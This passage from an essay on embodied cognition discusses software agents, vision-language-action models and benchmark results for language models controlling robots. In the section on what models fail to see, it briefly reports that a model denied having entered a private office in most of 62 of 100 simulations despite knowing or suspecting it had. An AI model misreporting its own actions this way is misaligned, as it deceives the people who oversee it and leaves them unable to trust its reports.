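Wallis thinks language models are stuck at the earlier stage, and he illustrates this with a simulated Roomba in a maze. The robot stores sequences of its own behaviours, such as going north, going west and eating. To decide what to do, it finds a past sequence that began like the present one and ended in eating, then follows the rest of it. It has no map and no goal in the usual sense. He suggests that a model that plays good chess is similarly completing a familiar sequence of moves. Chess notation records that a knight went to a certain square, but not that it is the same knight that moved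 three turns ago.

This shows how much can be done by continuing a sequence, but whether a given model works this way depends on what happens inside it. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported on a network they had trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that suited the new one. So the network had a representation of the board and wasn't just continuing a sequence. Together with the symbol-like mechanisms that other researchers have found in Llama, this makes it hard to say that language models in general lack reference to things, though it is unclear how far a result about Othello pieces applies to things like ducks.

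Wallis's position doesn't require a body. He writes that meaning is grounded less in the body than in the relationship between an agent and its surroundings, and he treats ChatGPT as an agent in a *social* world, where it has learned the practice of convincing people. By this definition, Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent would be embodied too. The two sides agree that meaning needs interaction but differ over whether to call that interaction embodiment.

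### Does a software agent have a body?

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had raised this issue in 1993, in a reply to Brooks called "Intelligence without Robots". He accepted Brooks's demand that researchers study complete agents in real surroundings instead of toy problems, but denied that the surroundings had to be physical. An operating system, he argued, is real, changes while the agent is working, and wasn't designed to be easy for artificial intelligence.

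Etzioni's group was building a "softbot", or software robot, for the Unix operating system. Its effectors were commands that change something, such as the one that moves a file, and its sensors were commands that report something, such as the one that lists the files in a directory. A softbot asked to find a document doesn't start with a complete model of the system, so it has to search, and other users may move files while it does. Etzioni thought softbots raised the interesting problems, such as how to plan with incomplete information, at a much lower cost than robots, whose builders spend much of their time on motors and sensors.

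He was right about the research, and today's language models that work on files and networks are effectively softbots. Whether they have bodies depends on which of the body's contributions we mean. They sense and act, and their actions affect what they sense next. Their thinking is also embedded, because they rely on their surroundings for part of it, as when an agent keeps its notes in a file. Their mistakes have consequences, since a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

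But almost everything that passes between a software agent and its files is a short string of characters. By Haugeland's bandwidth test, this is clearly an interface, so agent and files are separate components, much like Otto and his notebook. A file also usually stays the same while the agent works out what to do with it, whereas a governor's arms or a ball in the air keep moving. And a software agent has no body whose physical properties do part of the job, as the springiness of muscles helps to steady a reaching arm.

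If anything with sensors and effectors counted as a body, the claim that intelligence needs a body would be more plausible, but it would mean only that intelligence needs interaction. Vera and Simon similarly stretched the word "symbol" to cover reflexes. Brooks and Haugeland meant more than this by embodiment, and in their stricter sense, the software agents are evidence that much intelligent work doesn't need embodiment.

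Etzioni's example also doesn't answer Brooks's objection about the chair and the bananas, because in an operating system, too, people have done the sorting in advance. They have divided everything into files and directories, named each one, and fixed a small set of operations that anyone can perform on it. A softbot never has to work out where one file stops and the next begins. Its environment may be messy, but the things in it are already labeled, unlike the coat on the floor that Shakey's vision program couldn't describe.

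## Language models in control of robots

A robot that tidies a kitchen has to work out where one object stops and the next begins, because its input, unlike a computer's files, does not come already divided into units. Since about 2022, engineers have trained networks derived from language models to do this and to move a robot's arms. In autumn 2026, general models not built for robots began to do this too. These machines offer a test of Haugeland's argument about fingers. He thought that too much detail passes between mind and hand for them to be separate components connected by an interface, but a language model controlling a robot can exchange only the information that its engineers' interface transmits.

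### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", into robot movements. Engineers usually start from a network already trained on a huge collection of pictures and text, and train it further on recordings of a person steering a robot through the same task hundreds of times. The recordings pair the camera images from each moment with the movement the person had the robot make next.

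The trained model then works in a loop:

1. It cuts each image into small patches, and turns every patch and every piece of the instruction into a list of numbers.
2. Its layers combine these lists, so that the numbers for "mug" come to depend on the patches that show a mug.
3. From the result it produces the next movement. The robot carries this out, and the cameras supply new images.

Some models, such as Google's RT-1, produce movements as tokens, much as a language model produces words. They divide the range of each part of a movement into 256 steps. If a hand can move at most 5 cm forwards or back at a time, each step is about 0.4 mm, and the 180th step means 2 cm forwards. Other models, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, produce about a second of movement at once, as continuous numbers. Both designs do the same sorts of task, so this kind of control doesn't seem to need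 symbols in Pylyshyn's sense.

Training on pictures and text lets a robot act on words that never came up in its demonstrations. A robot whose demonstrations included only mugs and bowls may still pick up a toy dinosaur on request, because its model learned from captions what dinosaurs look like.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

A large model may take seconds to make a decision, which is too slow to keep a standing robot balanced. If the robot is treated as a rigid pole with its weight 70 cm above the floor, and it starts at rest with a lean of one degree, it will lean by about 21 degrees after a second. In the first fiftieth of a second, the lean grows by less than one per cent. The robot therefore needs a controller that corrects its balance many times a second, but the controller can be simple.

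Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, describe the usual solution, which has three layers. A general model looks at the scene and reasons about the task, a vision-language-action model turns its decisions into commands, and a fast controller moves the whole body. *HomeBody* uses the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 motorised joints. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) gives the rates for one way of running this robot. A network picks a target angle for every joint 50 times a second, and a simple formula sets the force of each motor 200 times a second:

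torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × speed of the joint.

Suppose Kp is 100, Kd is 2, and a joint is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian per second. The torque is then 10 − 2, or 8 newton metres. The first term pulls the joint towards the target, and the second slows it down, as friction in the hinges steadied Watt's governor.

The lowest layer can keep working while the top layer plans, as in Brooks's robots, but a top layer that plans from a description of the room is closer to Shakey. The delay at the top still matters for some tasks. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, attributes the delay to slow reasoning and limited internet speeds. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports on a planning model that has to identify the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its answers were 91.3%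 accurate and off by 0.96 seconds on average. If the coffee flows at 20 millilitres a second, stopping that late would pour about 19 millilitres too much.

### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had general language models control a simulated G1 by writing and running code, without a vision-language-action model in between. The robot had three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only its own notes and code from them. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

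GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, had 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model walked the robot to its goal each time without moving a package. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. The other six tasks were giving checkmate in one move, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, loading a dishwasher and loading a washing machine. In 90 attempts at the dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine's drum.

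The piano and the abacus are like Haugeland's game of pegs. A key is pressed or not and a bead is up or down, so small errors in the movement make no difference to the result. A shirt on a chair has no such list of positions, and each grasp changes its shape. The chess task, which Astra did not perform perfectly, is useful because it has both a digital part, finding the mate, and a bodily part, moving the piece and letting go of it without disturbing the rest.

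Simulated tests can be easier than real ones, but results on real robots are improving quickly too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF with 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. But 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that Astra and Fable both scored zero for physical control on Robots' Last Exam, a test with jobs such as making milk tea and working a till.

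Playground, a company that compares robot models across many benchmarks, ranks general language models first and second in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed for robots. A defender of embodiment would hardly have expected a model trained mostly on text and images to overtake models that learned from robot bodies. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system succeeded in at least four attempts out of five on 43% of tasks in November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

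### Metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Factory robots need to handle less variety but be more reliable. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the main trial, in which Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

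Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. The number of trials matters because, with 48 successes in 50, the robot's true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 would put it between about 95% and 97%. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, a robot that filled containers of ten would fill only about two in three without error.

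The robot also had extra training. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited a few weeks of it with a large improvement and said that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. The trial is therefore good evidence that a planner and a separate controller can do one repetitive job with rigid parts in a real factory, but it provides little evidence about whether the same robot could do the next job along the line.

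### What the models fail to see

Some robot failures that look like clumsiness may begin with errors in perception. A robot has to judge what it sees many times in a row. If it is right 97% of the time and a task needs twenty correct judgements, it will get through without a mistake only 54% of the time. That figure is too low for a robot that can look again, which was Brooks's reason for using the world as its own model, though looking again helps only if the second look is better than the first.

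Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, compared how five Claude models behaved when they read about everyday situations with how they behaved when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. In text the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations that would bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of the rate in real homes. Still, a model that knows in text not to give knives to toddlers can fail to apply this when it has to recognise the knife and the toddler for itself. This is roughly what one would expect from Harnad's symbol grounding problem, although more training on images might well fix it.

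Some failures were not visual errors. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

### Waymo's cars and a closed road

The most widely used robots that work among the public are cars, and they owe their success to extensive internal representations. Waymo's driverless taxis carry detailed maps made in advance. They use cameras, radar and lasers to find their place on the map, track everything moving nearby, and predict where each vehicle and pedestrian will go next. Haugeland's driver could rely on the road itself to follow the bends of Interstate 880, but Waymo's cars also store the bends in their maps.

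If builders have closed a stretch of road since the engineers made the map, the map is wrong, as Shakey's list would be if somebody moved a box. The car's cameras and lasers can still pick up the barriers. Police cars holding back the traffic are a harder problem, because a system could measure their position perfectly and still treat them as obstacles to drive around, when a human driver would see them as an order to stop. A more accurate sensor wouldn't solve this, just as it wouldn't have helped Fodor and Pylyshyn's lost sailor recognize the Pole Star.

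Cars also have an unusually simple body. The planner essentially has to output only two numbers, a steering angle and a speed, whereas a G1 has 29 joint angles to control. This may be partly why machines could drive in cities before they could load a washing machine.

### Brooks on touch

In September 2025 Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the companies building humanoid robots were leaving out touch, the sense that matters most for hands. Many of them hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models by collecting enormous amounts of data and letting a network learn everything from it. Brooks replied that in all three cases engineers had first prepared the data in ways that copied part of human perception. Speech systems, for instance, cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands,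 a method that grew out of research on which parts of a telephone signal a listener needs.

Humanoid companies such as Figure and Tesla were training robot hands on video of people working, which does not record force or touch. According to Fortune (2025), the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. Brooks thought it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human hands within decades.

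He relied on his colleague Benjie Holson's list of fifteen challenges that any eight-year-old can manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Holson has since partly changed his mind. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers. He had expected putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence did both using more demonstrations and no sensors except cameras. A camera can often detect what a finger would feel, because soft things visibly bend and slipping objects visibly move.

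Other results fit Brooks better. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists scores for an earlier Gemini model controlling a humanoid with fingered hands. The robot sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. A plausible reason is that a bulb comes out if the hand keeps turning, but to screw one in, the hand has to detect when the thread catches, and the bulb and fingers hide the thread from the camera.

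The next version did much better on such tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, while the previous model always failed at both. Brooks's timescale of decades looks much too long for tasks like these. His claim about touch is harder to judge from these results, since they don't measure how close a robot without touch can get to matching a human hand.

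### How narrow can the interface be?

Haugeland's test depends on how much passes between two things, which we can estimate for these robots. *HomeBody* connects GPT Astra directly to a small library of skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. With three skills and, say, thirty objects or places to apply them to, there are 90 possible commands, so seven bits (yes-or-no answers) are enough to pick one. Setting the robot's 29 joint angles, each to one part in a thousand, 50 times a second, takes about 14,500 bits a second. If the model sends one command every ten seconds, the robot's own controller handles about twenty thousand times as much detail as the model does.

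Using only this narrow channel, the robot tidied an unfamiliar kitchen and fetched medicine that was out of view when the task began. Huh and colleagues did no extra training for that kitchen. The system stores images of what it has passed, along with their locations, and the model uses them to decide where to go, so it does represent absent things, as Kirsh would have insisted it must. Two tasks in one kitchen are too few to establish a success rate, but they do show that a planner can act in a physical room without sensory feedback from every movement.

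A wider channel between model and robot doesn't necessarily help. In earlier tests, the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, though they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already produce the movements. But the channel can also be too narrow. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov 2026) compared ways of using GPT-6 Astra with a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test when it chose among ready-made movements based on text descriptions, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it steered from camera images. Both the commands and the feedback differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. In *HomeBody* the commands are as brief as the ready-made movements in Toropov's test, but the model gets back images and the outcome of every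 skill. Brief commands are probably enough if the planner gets detailed feedback.

For walking, carrying, pressing keys and sorting rigid parts, planner and body can be separate components in Haugeland's sense. They also pass Clark's test, because an engineer can replace either one. Huh and colleagues describe the language model in their system as replaceable. Google DeepMind (2025) found that tasks a model had learned only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, also worked on the humanoid Apollo and on a third robot, and that transfer worked in the other direction too. This should have been harder if the details of a body shaped all the higher levels of control.

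Haugeland could answer that the engineers have only moved the boundary. Below the interface, the controller and the limbs still exchange forces and angles hundreds of times a second, and much of the robot's skill lies in that exchange. That seems right, and it is also what Pylyshyn would have said about functional architecture. A robot built in layers also doesn't show that people have layers, and engineers don't always want them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, trained a single network that goes straight from an instruction and the sensed position of the body to low-level movements. They describe this as doing without any intermediate representation, by which they mean that no separate module passes a description to another. The network may still form representations internally.

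The failures in the simulated laundry room are hard to explain. They might come from the interface, but they might equally come from the three-fingered hands, poor sight or having only five attempts to practise. One way to separate these causes would be to have a person operate the same robot through the same commands and camera. If the person could fill the washing machine, the interface and the hands would be good enough, and the fault would lie in the model.

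More training data could change many of the scores and, judging by recent progress, will do so quickly, but Brooks is right that it can't supply information that never reaches the network. Suppose that a crooked bulb and a straight one look the same to the robot's cameras, and that its motors report the same resistance for both. The network then receives the same input in both cases and has to respond in the same way, however many demonstrations it has learned from. The keys and the peanut butter show that far fewer tasks are like this than Brooks or Holson supposed. Researchers can find the rest by taking a robot that no longer improves with more demonstrations and testing whether force sensors in its fingers help.
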